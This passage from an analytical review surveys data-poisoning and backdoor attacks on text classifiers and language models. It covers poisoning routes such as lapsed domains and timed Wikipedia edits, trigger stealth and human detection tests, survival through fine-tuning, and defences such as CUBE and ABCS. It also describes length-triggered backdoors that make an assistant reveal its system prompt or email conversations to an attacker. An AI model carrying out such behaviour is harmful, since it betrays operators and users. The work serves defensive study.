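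The buyer of a domain can't change the captions but can replace the images in entries that already have a suitable caption, which has the same effect as a false label. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. By replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made a model misclassify one chosen image 60% of the time. By replacing another 1,000, chosen for captions whose images the dataset marked as unsafe, they made an image filter flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time. Neither attack is a backdoor, because each affects a single image and has no trigger that works on others, but they show that an attacker can afford enough poisoned data to change a model's behavior. A text dataset that consisted of a list of web pages would have the same weakness.

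The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user detect a replaced image, and the most popular download tool can now check these hashes. Three similar datasets released after the paper first appeared have no hashes.

An attacker can poison Wikipedia's text by editing articles just before they are copied into a snapshot of the encyclopedia. Lapsed domains don't matter here because Wikipedia distributes its text as files. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied. English Wikipedia makes its snapshots on fixed dates and copies the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles would be copied. From 18 months of editing records, they estimated that an attacker who timed the edits well could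 get them into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates of up to 25.3%.

The researchers did not edit Wikipedia to test this, and they acknowledge that edit limits and bans would probably keep anyone from poisoning so much of it. But an attacker would need to poison far less. They propose holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem.

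Poisoned public text can reach a text classifier mainly through pre-training. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in BERT's training text, but none of that text carries the labels of a later task. Someone who poisons it has even less control than someone who releases a pre-trained model, because other people control the pre-training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, describes attacks on web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". That is a fair description of attackers' access to the data, but they still have to produce a backdoor that survives the later training.

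### Routes into downloaded models

Sites such as Hugging Face let people share models with strangers. An attacker could open an account with a name that resembles a well-known organization's and wait for users to confuse the two. If a site lets new users take over abandoned account names, old links could lead to the new owner's files, as happens with lapsed web domains. An attacker may not need to impersonate anyone, because a developer looking for a toxicity detector may be happy to use a stranger's fine-tuned version of a familiar model if it seems to work well.

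Many companies build on other people's models. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners. Of these, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. The survey did not cover where the models came from, which matters because downloading a model from its original developer carries a different risk from downloading an unknown user's version.

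Developers choosing between datasets or models often take the one with the best benchmark score. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this habit with poisoned data that both plants a backdoor and raises the model's score on a public benchmark. In one of the paper's three tasks, classifying the sentiment of tweets, the trigger is any mention of AI as a subject and the target label is "negative". The attacker doesn't need to insert anything into the tweets, because people will unknowingly set off the backdoor whenever they write about AI.

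In tests of Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B on the three tasks in five scenarios, the benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the attacks succeeded between 82.33% and 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. In some of the scenarios, the attacker poisons the benchmark's own test examples, and a developer trains on them to get a higher score. Even when the developer had a language model write new examples based on the poisoned ones and then discarded any that were too similar to the originals, the attacks still succeeded at least 90.33% of the time.

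The improvement in scores that Wu and colleagues report shows that poisoned data can still be useful, but not that a developer would prefer it to clean data. For tweets and multiple-choice questions, they compare the poisoned model with the same model before any further training, and clean training data for the task would probably raise the score too. An attacker who controls both the training data and the benchmark does have an advantage, because they can build the same shortcut into both, and clean training data wouldn't teach that shortcut. But the attacker first has to persuade developers to care about the benchmark.

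### Documented cases

The clearest real cases of poisoning come from spam filters that learn from users' reports. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, describe spammers who used bots to control large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes caused filters to mislabel spam as legitimate and let the spammers keep sending from the same network addresses for longer. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) at least four large-scale attempts to use the same tactic against Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say whether any of them changed the filter's behavior.

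These attackers wanted filters to become more lenient towards their mail, and neither account mentions a trigger. The cases still matter for backdoors because they show that criminals will supply false labels in bulk when a system accepts labels from the public. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the previous one, and requiring it to pass a fixed test set before release. The limit on contributions would also make it harder to plant a backdoor. The comparison and the test set would probably miss one unless the test messages happened to contain the trigger.

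In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found two reports of poisoning among the 139 respondents. One respondent described the sabotage by labelers, and another said only that someone had retrained machine learning systems to give false outputs. A third described an accident that had looked like poisoning, in which a badly configured filter let one family of malware dominate the training data.

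Demonstrations are far more common than incidents. Besides the SpamBayes attack described earlier, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated a more focused version that blocks particular messages the victim is expecting. Mason (2008) replied in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he hadn't seen spammers using such attacks.

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on web-scale datasets by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of the images. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found no malicious cases in LAION-400M either, but that search was much less thorough because they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one changed image. An attacker who replaced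 1,000 images on obscure domains could easily have escaped notice.

In 2026, activists began openly encouraging people to poison AI training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that gives website owners links to faulty program code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The organizers say they want to damage AI systems. When the campaign launched in January, it was unclear how many sites would take part or whether companies would filter the material out. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August and had once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false claim from a page it has just retrieved,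 so this doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training data. Both campaigns spread bad information without using a trigger or target label.

Malicious code in model files is a real problem, but it is separate from backdoored classifiers and can easily be mistaken for evidence of them because the terms overlap. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites a report on malicious Hugging Face models with a "silent backdoor". *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a press report of 100 "malicious code-execution models" on the same site. In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a machine, so a malicious model file may contain a classifier whose predictions haven't been tampered with, or one that doesn't work at all. These files show that attackers are willing to upload harmful models and hope that strangers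 will download them.

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor in a deployed text classifier.

### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners can help show how many organizations are exposed. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that third parties could access the training data in 6.6% of cases and could not in 71.6%. The remaining participants gave other answers or none. A backdoor attacker also has to submit text to the finished model, and only 4.7% of participants allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the model.

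Those figures cover direct access to the final training set, not poison that enters through public sources. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% took none of it from public sources, but about 17% took more than half. Grosse and colleagues compared the share of public data across the whole sample with the amount of data that attackers alter in 32 backdoor papers from an image-focused review.

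| Share of training data | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Practitioners who take this much from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 20 | at most 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 0 | at most 30.3% |

They conclude that researchers most often study the range that is least common in practice. If anything, the comparison overstates the attacker's access, because a company that takes half its data from the public web does not let any one person write that half. The table is a better guide to how many companies have some exposure than to how much poisoned data an attacker could place.

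Surveys of what practitioners fear are harder to use. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organizations, most in security-sensitive fields. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and four chose backdoored models. None chose a supply-chain attack, although this is one of the main ways a backdoored model would reach them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of poisoning because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016.

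Concern also depends on who is asked. In Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), two companies that sold other kinds of spam filter said poisoning worked against filters based on word statistics, while two makers of such filters said it didn't. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) found no correlation between a background in machine learning and concern about its security. The 2022 survey included an impossible attack as a check. Participants rated it less relevant than the real ones, but some still reported high concern about it.

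### Why there are so few known attacks

Attackers may not bother with backdoors because they have easier options. One security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were "spearphishing and malware on the box" and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against antivirus programs until one gets through. He also recalls a spammer who got around Gmail by adding an invisible attachment full of reputable web addresses. Neither method requires access to training data, and the attacker finds out quickly whether it worked. Someone who poisons a filter's training data has to wait for the owner to retrain the filter, and the owner may discard the poisoned examples first.

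In the 2022 survey, fourteen of the practitioners who considered poisoning irrelevant said that outsiders couldn't access their data, and eight doubted that an attacker would be motivated to try. In the later survey, Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few incidents have come to light.

But evasion isn't always easier. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a component of Kaspersky's spam filter that outsiders can't interact with directly, so spammers can't try out messages on it until one succeeds. Kaspersky considers poisoning a far more dangerous threat to this component.

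The other explanation is that some attacks succeed and nobody notices. A good backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. In 2020, 22 of the 25 organizations that answered the question told Kumar and colleagues they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The Gmail attacks came to light when spammers submitted huge numbers of false reports. A few hundred spread over several months would have been much harder to spot. Surveys can't settle the matter, because respondents can report only the attacks they know about. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale that they were no use.

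The known cases fit both explanations. They come from systems that accept labels from the public, where poisoning is easy, but large mail providers are also unusually well equipped to detect it. For attacks on one particular filter, the effort required is probably the better explanation, since a spammer who can keep rewriting a message has little reason to poison the training data and wait. That explanation is less convincing for released models, which are easy to upload and can spread to many users. However, uploaders can't control who downloads them. A backdoor that lets abuse through is useful only if the attacker can find a site that runs the model and post there, so many poisoned models could sit on a public host without ever causing an incident that anyone would record.

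## Why a backdoor is hard to notice

A poisoned model may never cause a recorded incident, so its users may have to find the backdoor some other way. Researchers who call backdoors insidious think users are unlikely to find them. "Insidious" covers three separate claims: that testing on ordinary text doesn't reveal the backdoor, that people who read the poisoned text don't spot it, and that further training on clean data doesn't remove it. Each claim is true of only some triggers.

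### What ordinary testing can reveal

The syntactic trigger in *Hidden Killer* is a structure that occurs in about 0.01% of the SST-2 training sentences. If it is equally rare in the test set of 1,821 sentences, the chance that the test set contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1821} \approx 0.17$$

That sentence would also have to be negative, because the backdoor only makes the model answer "positive". The probability that the backdoor causes at least one error is therefore about 9%, and one error lowers accuracy by 1/1,821, or 0.05 percentage points. Random variation has a much larger effect, since the measured accuracy of a model that is right 91% of the time has a standard error of about 0.7 points on a test set of this size.

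A more common trigger is easier to notice. The table assumes that half of the sentences are negative and that the trigger always works.

| Share of ordinary sentences with the trigger | Chance that the test set contains one | Expected errors from the backdoor | Greatest expected loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 17% | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 84% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1% | nearly 100% | 9 | 0.5 |
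| 5% | nearly 100% | 46 | 2.5 |

The same arithmetic supports the suspicion that BERT had learned the paraphrasing program's wording as well as the syntax. Qi and colleagues used a structure found in 32.16% of sentences as the trigger. If the structure alone set off the backdoor, the model should have mislabeled about 14% of all ordinary sentences. But its accuracy was only 3.7 points lower than when the trigger was the rarest structure, so most ordinary sentences with the common structure evidently did not set off the backdoor.

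Testing is even less useful if the test examples come from the poisoned dataset. A developer who sets aside part of a downloaded dataset for testing will include some poisoned examples, and the backdoored model will predict their false labels. At the 20% poisoning rate in *Hidden Killer*, BERT would classify about 90.93% of the ordinary sentences correctly and assign the false label to about 98.18% of the poisoned ones, which would also count as correct. Its measured accuracy would be about 92.4%, slightly above the clean model's 92.20%.

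Crude attacks do show up in testing. Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT using IMDB film reviews and then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 data. With the simplest attack, accuracy was 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. Their improved method, RIPPLES, raised it to 92.2%. A developer with a private dataset might not notice even the larger loss, because they would have no clean model to compare with. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), which describes the POR attack, likewise concludes from five backdoored models that accuracy is a poor indicator of a backdoor.

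A trigger can be the length of the input rather than its wording. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give the target label whenever the input exceeded a certain length. On news topics, with a threshold of 90 tokens, the attack on Gemma 3 4B succeeded 99.49% of the time. Clean accuracy barely changed, but they measured it only on inputs that did not meet the length condition. The model's owner would see nearly all long news items labelled "world", the target label, if the test set included plenty of them, but would see nothing wrong if the test items were all short.

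### What readers notice

Qi and colleagues tested whether people could spot poisoned sentences. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones from SST-2. Three annotators judged whether each sentence was original human writing or had been altered by a machine, and the final label was the majority vote.

The results are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision, $P$, is the share of flagged sentences that really are poisoned. Recall, $R$, is the share of poisoned sentences that the annotators flag. The F1 score is

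$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and it is high only when both are high. As a percentage, it was 72.50 for inserted words, 86.77 for an inserted sentence and 9.90 for the syntactic trigger.

Qi and colleagues also give F1 scores for the normal sentences, which are enough to work out roughly what the annotators did. With inserted words, they flagged 40 sentences, 29 of them correctly. With the inserted sentence, they caught about 38 of the 40 poisoned examples. With the syntactic trigger, they caught about two and raised few or no false alarms. Their F1 score of 9.90 for the syntactic trigger is below the 20 or so that someone would get by flagging 40 of the 200 sentences at random, because they hardly flagged anything. This means that the paraphrases did not strike them as machine-made.

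This is good evidence that a casual reader who sees these sentences one at a time would accept them. It is weaker evidence about someone inspecting a dataset, who can also see the labels, because the annotators did not have to judge whether "positive" was the right label for a complaint. An inspector can also compare sentences. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a fifth of the training sentences would open with a clause beginning with a word such as "when", "if" or "as", a structure that the original data hardly contains. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) argues more generally that when triggers are uniform, people can easily spot what the poisoned examples have in common.

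### Readers who know what to look for

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) reports a more demanding test. Seven hired students, all native English speakers, first labeled the sentiment of poisoned and clean film reviews and compared paraphrases with the originals. After a practice round with examples, they picked the texts that stood out from pages of 20, half of them poisoned. The test covered ten attacks, with 20 poisoned texts for each.

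| Trigger | Poisoned texts missed (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 22.1 | 95.7 |
| Syntactic | 37.9 | 80.6 |
| Biblical style, written by a language model | 36.4 | 99.6 |
| Tweet style, written by a language model | 54.3 | 95.9 |
| One subtle feature of style (five versions) | 45.0–76.4 | 72.0–99.8 |
| Plain paraphrase, no particular style | 93.6 | 10.9 |

These readers caught 62% of the syntactic examples, compared with about 5% for the vote in *Hidden Killer*. The students had seen examples, they knew that many of the texts were poisoned, and the figures count each person's judgment separately. A professional inspector would probably catch a share between these two. The percentages also leave out false alarms, so a reader who flagged every text would score 100%.

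The syntactic trigger was even easier to notice from its labels. You and Lowd were testing clean-label attacks, but by majority vote only 17.7% of the syntactic examples matched their labels, compared with 92.9% of the original reviews. In one case, the program turned a remark about a "routine, harmless diversion" into "If it's routine, it's not there," which is not clearly praise or criticism. The 17.7% figure is imprecise because it rests on 20 sentences at most, but it is far too low for the attack to count as clean-label.

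The subtle style triggers are better evidence that a backdoor can be hard to notice. Instead of using a whole style such as biblical English, You and Lowd had a language model give each text a single feature, such as old-fashioned words or short, choppy sentences. In all five versions of the attack, at least 93% of the texts matched their labels. The version based on short sentences succeeded 99.8% of the time, and readers missed 64.3% of its texts. The plain paraphrases were the hardest to spot but made the least effective attack, because there was little in them for the model to learn.

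### Fluency and grammar scores

Researchers often use software instead of readers to judge how natural poisoned text looks. Qi and colleagues measured perplexity and counted grammar errors with an automatic checker. The average perplexity was 186.72 for the syntactic examples, 224.36 for normal sentences and 302.28 for examples with inserted words. Cui and colleagues later made similar measurements on three datasets. The table gives the average number of grammar errors that each trigger added to a text. Its first column is calculated from the averages in *Hidden Killer*.

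| Trigger | SST-2, Qi and colleagues | SST-2, Cui and colleagues | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| Syntactic | 0.43 | 0.71 | 3.30 | 5.14 |
| Biblical style | – | −2.61 | −0.34 | −1.07 |

On film reviews, the syntactic trigger does little damage by either measure. It adds more than three errors to hateful posts, which average 14 words, and more than five to news items. The human test in *Hidden Killer* used only film reviews, the dataset where the paraphrases are cleanest, so it doesn't establish that readers would also miss 95% of the paraphrased news items.

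A backdoor may also be easy to hide in film reviews, where a few extra errors hardly stand out. The sentences in SST-2, a film review dataset, are in lower case with extra spaces around the punctuation, and the checker found an average of 3.51 errors per normal sentence.

The scores are a poor substitute for readers. Inserted sentences add almost no grammar errors, and You and Lowd found that they also scored highest on ParaScore, an automatic measure of paraphrase quality. Yet readers caught them more often than any other trigger, because the same remark about a 3D movie kept appearing in reviews of other films. Low perplexity can also mislead. On the hateful posts, Cui and colleagues found that syntactic paraphrasing lowered perplexity but added many grammar errors.

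### Whether anyone reads the training data

Poisoned examples can escape notice because nobody looks at them. Yan and colleagues, who designed the *BITE* attack, assume that developers will probably read some of their training data, and add that more advanced developers may check it more carefully. You and Lowd point out that companies such as Scale AI and Appen sell human labeling and data cleaning, even for very large datasets.

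Reading a whole fine-tuning dataset is affordable. You and Lowd allowed an hour and a half for 400 texts and paid $18 an hour. At those rates, one person could read SST-2 in about 26 hours for $470, and the 108,000 items of AG's News in about 405 hours for $7,300. Nobody could read a language model's pre-training text this way.

Most developers would read a sample, if anything. If a share $r$ of the dataset is poisoned and a reader catches a share $d$ of the poisoned texts, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of $m$ texts is $1 - (1 - rd)^m$. For a sample of 100 texts:

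| Poisoning rate | Reader catches 5% | Reader catches 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 46% |
| 0.08% | 0.4% | 5% |

The two columns use the catch rates for the syntactic trigger in the two experiments, and the last row is close to the poisoning rate at which a rare word was enough to backdoor a model trained on MNLI. At a 20% poisoning rate, even a careless reader would probably find something in a modest inspection, but at 0.08%, a well-prepared reader would usually find nothing. The reader would also have to recognize the odd text as part of an attack. In You and Lowd's test, readers disagreed with the labels of about 7% of the original reviews, so a single mislabeled review is not a reason to suspect an attack.

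None of this helps someone who downloads a finished model without its training data. People usually don't read the triggered messages that later reach the classifier either, because a spam filter or toxicity detector is meant to save them from reading everything.

### When innocent users set off the backdoor

A backdoor can also be discovered by accident. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* that this can easily happen when the trigger is a sentence. They trained BERT on IMDB with the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", then inserted only parts of it into negative reviews.

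| Inserted text | Clean model (%) | Backdoored model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 6.21 | 95.97 |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.90 | 94.41 |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.70 | 92.65 |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.77 | 39.59 |

The percentages are the share of negative reviews that the model classified as positive. Few people would write the whole trigger sentence, but many might write one of its fragments. Yang and colleagues define a trigger's false triggered rate as the average success rate of such fragments and estimate it from five plausible ones. For sentence triggers on five datasets, the rate ranged from 55.23% to 99.23%. In another design, the backdoor needed three separate words to appear together, and the training data included correctly labeled texts with only two of them. This cut the rate to between 4.11%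 and 10.27%.

These figures measure how often a fragment works once someone has written it, not how often people write one. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured how often triggers fire by accident in ordinary traffic, testing three backdoored tool-using language models on 5,000 general queries. One-word triggers fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, and combinations of two or more words fired on 0.3% or fewer. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand accidental activations in a million queries, although someone would still have to notice them.

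How noticeable a backdoor is depends on its target label. Yang and colleagues worry about reviewers who see the system misread their opinions. But in a toxicity detector with the target label "acceptable", a polite post that happens to contain the trigger phrase still gets the correct label. The backdoor can cause errors only on abusive posts, and the people who wrote them won't complain. Moderators would see one more missed post among many. If the target label is "toxic", as in the experiments by Liu and Zou, innocent users would find their comments blocked, and the phrase those comments share might soon become obvious.

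Some attackers want ordinary users to set off the backdoor by accident. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers for "positive". The attack succeeded every time, and the model was 92% accurate on ordinary text. Every customer who complained about one of those companies by name would set off the backdoor. A company name looks natural to a reader, but anyone who tested the model on complaints about those companies would find the backdoor.

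An attacker faces a trade-off when choosing a trigger. Chen and colleagues found that common trigger words are harder to detect but make the model misclassify clean text that happens to contain them. Rare words avoid those errors but look out of place. A syntactic trigger that is rare in film reviews can still cause errors on other kinds of text.

Backdoors triggered by length can also activate too early. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input reached 64 tokens, but it did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens. They also built a backdoor that makes an assistant email the conversation to an attacker once it is long enough. The assistant did this in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 78.1% of those with at least 700. Since nobody has to type anything unusual, the attacker doesn't have to deliver a trigger, but ordinary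 users have many chances to notice something wrong.

### Whether clean training removes the backdoor

Many people who download a model train it further on their own data, and one might expect this clean fine-tuning to erase a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues explain when it will. Let $L_P$ be the loss on triggered texts, which is low while the backdoor works, and $L_{FT}$ the loss on the clean data. After one small training step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on triggered texts changes by approximately

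$$-\eta \, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}$$

Each gradient, written $\nabla$, gives the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the loss on triggered texts rises and the backdoor weakens. But if the trigger never occurs in the clean data, training barely changes the weights specific to it, so the product may be close to zero, and the backdoor survives. This is one reason attackers prefer rare words as triggers. Common words appear often in clean data with correct labels, and those examples counteract the false association.

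Kurita and colleagues designed RIPPLES to survive clean fine-tuning, and it still succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning on SST-2 with the usual settings. When they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and cut the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 32 to 8, success fell to between 50.0% and 63.1%. Changing only the learning rate lowered success to 65.0%, while changing only the batch size left it at 99.7%. The faster training reduced a clean model's accuracy by two points. On spam, RIPPLES succeeded only about 60% of the time even with the usual settings, which Kurita and colleagues attributed to the strong signs of spam in the messages themselves.

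The syntactic trigger usually still worked after clean fine-tuning, even though the attack takes no special steps to withstand it. *Hidden Killer* reports that after this training the attack still succeeded 91.53% of the time on SST-2 and more than 99% on the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues found that even a clean BERT gives the target label to about 25% of the SST-2 paraphrases, so removing the backdoor completely would not have reduced the SST-2 figure to zero. Of the paraphrases that a clean model labels correctly, the backdoored model still mislabeled at least 89% after fine-tuning, compared with about 98% before it.

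Other experiments vary the data used for clean training.

| Work | Trigger | Data used to plant it | Clean training data | Success afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Rare words (RIPPLES) | IMDB | SST-2 | 100 |
| Cui and colleagues | Rare words (RIPPLES) | SST-2 | IMDB | 16.81 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rare word | Amazon reviews | IMDB | 95.65 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rare word | Jigsaw (toxic comments) | Twitter | 34.39 |
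| Yang and colleagues | Fixed sentence | Amazon reviews | IMDB | 96.06 |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed sentence | Jigsaw | Twitter | 99.97 |
| Yang and colleagues | Three words together | Yelp reviews | IMDB | 40.21 |
| Wen and colleagues | Input length | Programming tasks | AG's News | about 40 |

Cui and colleagues' conclusion that a large clean dataset erases most backdoors looks even weaker given the results of Yang and colleagues, whose rare-word backdoors survived training on the same IMDB reviews. One difference is that Yang and colleagues planted the backdoor with Amazon reviews, a far larger set than SST-2. Their explanation for the backdoor's failure on Twitter fits the gradient argument. Some swear words in the tweets contain the trigger as a fragment, so the clean data taught the model the correct label for texts containing it.

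A high attack success rate after clean training doesn't always prove that a backdoor survived. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, only one attack still exceeded 90% after training on IMDB. That attack adds whole generated sentences, and the altered texts score only 7.10 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, so a clean model might well have changed its answer too.

The length backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* survived training on a different task. Wen and colleagues used programming questions to train a model to reveal its system prompt when the input was long enough, then trained it to classify news. It still revealed the prompt on about 40% of sufficiently long inputs. Its accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model with the same training, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. This is evidence that a backdoor can persist, but it comes from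 a model that reveals text, not a classifier that returns a false label. Clean training on the same task might remove more of the backdoor, because it would include long inputs with correct answers. When Wen and colleagues mixed 100 such examples into the poisoned data for a news classifier, the attack's success rate fell to 94.90% for a trigger based on a length threshold and 78.12% for one based on an exact length.

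### Which triggers are insidious, and in what sense

The evidence supports a different verdict for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Does ordinary testing miss it? | Do readers miss the poisoned text? | Does it survive clean training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Yes, if the attack is well made | Usually not | Often, but the data and learning rate matter a great deal |
| Fixed sentence | Usually, though users may set it off by accident | No | Yes, at least 96% success in these tests |
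| Syntactic | Yes on film reviews, less certain on other text | Yes if unprepared, mostly not if prepared | Yes, at least 91% success on three datasets |
| One subtle feature of style | Yes | About half to three quarters of the time | Unknown |
| Input length | Only if the test texts are too short | Yes, unless they check the labels | Partly, about 40% in one test |

An attacker rarely needs all three. Someone who releases a poisoned dataset has to hide the trigger from people who read the data, but the backdoor may not need to survive retraining, since the victims may have no clean data to retrain on. A subtle style is then the best choice in the table, and a fixed sentence is a poor one. Someone who releases a model doesn't have to hide the trigger from readers, so a fixed sentence that any annotator would catch can work very well if the backdoor survives any further training by the user.

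## How well defences find or remove backdoors

Clean fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, but it was not designed as a defence. The argument's sixth premise, that defences do not reliably help, has to hold for methods designed to find or remove backdoors. What those methods can do depends on what the defender has access to. A developer who trained a classifier on a downloaded dataset can search the data for poison. Someone who downloaded a finished model has its weights and perhaps some clean data. The operator of a classifier hosted by someone else may be able to check only its inputs and outputs.

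### Cleaning the training data

Cui and colleagues propose CUBE, which uses the backdoor's effect on a model to filter the training data. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each text, the list of numbers from which it computes the label. Texts with the trigger tend to get similar representations whatever else they contain, because the trigger alone decides their label. CUBE reduces each representation to ten numbers, groups nearby texts into clusters and keeps only the largest cluster for each label. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining texts.

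Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on BERT at a poisoning rate of 10%. Each cell below gives two attack success rates in per cent, first after CUBE and then for their clean model. Perfect filtering would make the two rates equal.

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 15.90 / 12.28 | 100 / 7.81 | 0.72 / 0.89 |
| Fixed sentence | 24.01 / 15.35 | 4.99 / 7.97 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
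| Syntactic | 45.61 / 32.46 | 10.47 / 7.72 | 5.72 / 4.96 |
| Style | 22.43 / 29.02 | 5.92 / 3.78 | 4.71 / 5.01 |

In ten of the twelve tests, CUBE came within nine points of perfect filtering. On unpoisoned datasets, it lowered accuracy by less than half a point. But it had no effect when the triggers were rare words in hate speech data, perhaps because the poisoned posts didn't form a separate cluster. A defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell that the defence had failed.

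Trigger Breaker, by Shen and colleagues, leaves the poison in the data and tries to stop the model from learning it. It first blends pairs of training examples. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the representations of two texts and $y_1$ and $y_2$ their labels, the model trains on

$$v = (1-\lambda)v_1 + \lambda v_2, \qquad y = (1-\lambda)y_1 + \lambda y_2$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. Suppose one text is a triggered complaint with the false label "positive" and the other an honest complaint labeled "negative". The correct answer for the blend is half positive and half negative, so the trigger no longer guarantees the attacker's label. Trigger Breaker also shuffles the words of each sentence, which destroys the sentence structure that serves as a syntactic trigger.

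On SST-2 with BERT, combining blending and shuffling cut the attack success rate difference for the syntactic trigger from 72.72 to 17.66 points, while clean accuracy stayed at 90.54%. Either one alone cut it to about 22 points. On the other two datasets, 23 to 28 points remained. The difference is lower than the attack's actual success rate, which was still about 43% on SST-2 if Shen and colleagues subtracted the same clean model's errors as before. Their comparison with ONION, a filter for incoming text, is unreliable because the differences they list for ONION are identical to those with no defence.

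### Three methods from 2026

Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, don't try to find every poisoned example. They select a smaller set of training examples that is very likely to be clean, and train on that. Their method, ABCS, measures how uncertain the model is about each example with the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

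Here $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With two classes, the entropy is about 0.06 when the model gives one label a probability of 99%, and about 0.61 when it gives one 70%. Models become confident about triggered examples early in training because the trigger is easy to learn. ABCS averages each example's entropy over many passes through the data and keeps the examples with the highest averages. After each pass, it also lowers the model's confidence on examples that already have high entropy, which widens the entropy gap between them and the poisoned examples.

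Most tests of ABCS used images, so the evidence for text is thinner. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures, ABCS kept about 55% of the data, and at most 0.54% of what it kept was poisoned. Eight attacks then succeeded 1.84% of the time on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the text dataset SST-2, attacks triggered by rare words succeeded 4.9% of the time after ABCS, and those using the syntactic trigger succeeded 12.7% of the time. Clean accuracy was around 92% in both cases.

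*BadLLM-TG* uses a language model to reconstruct the trigger. The defender trains a classifier on the poisoned data and guesses the target label from the examples on which the classifier's confidence changes most in early training. Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, then searches texts with that label for a suspicious pattern and adds it to texts with other labels. The poisoned classifier's output on the altered texts shows whether the guess was good, and the language model revises its instructions accordingly. In one example, it picked out the odd string "cf" in a film review and inserted it into another review, which flipped the prediction. Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on texts that contain the reconstructed trigger but keep their original labels.

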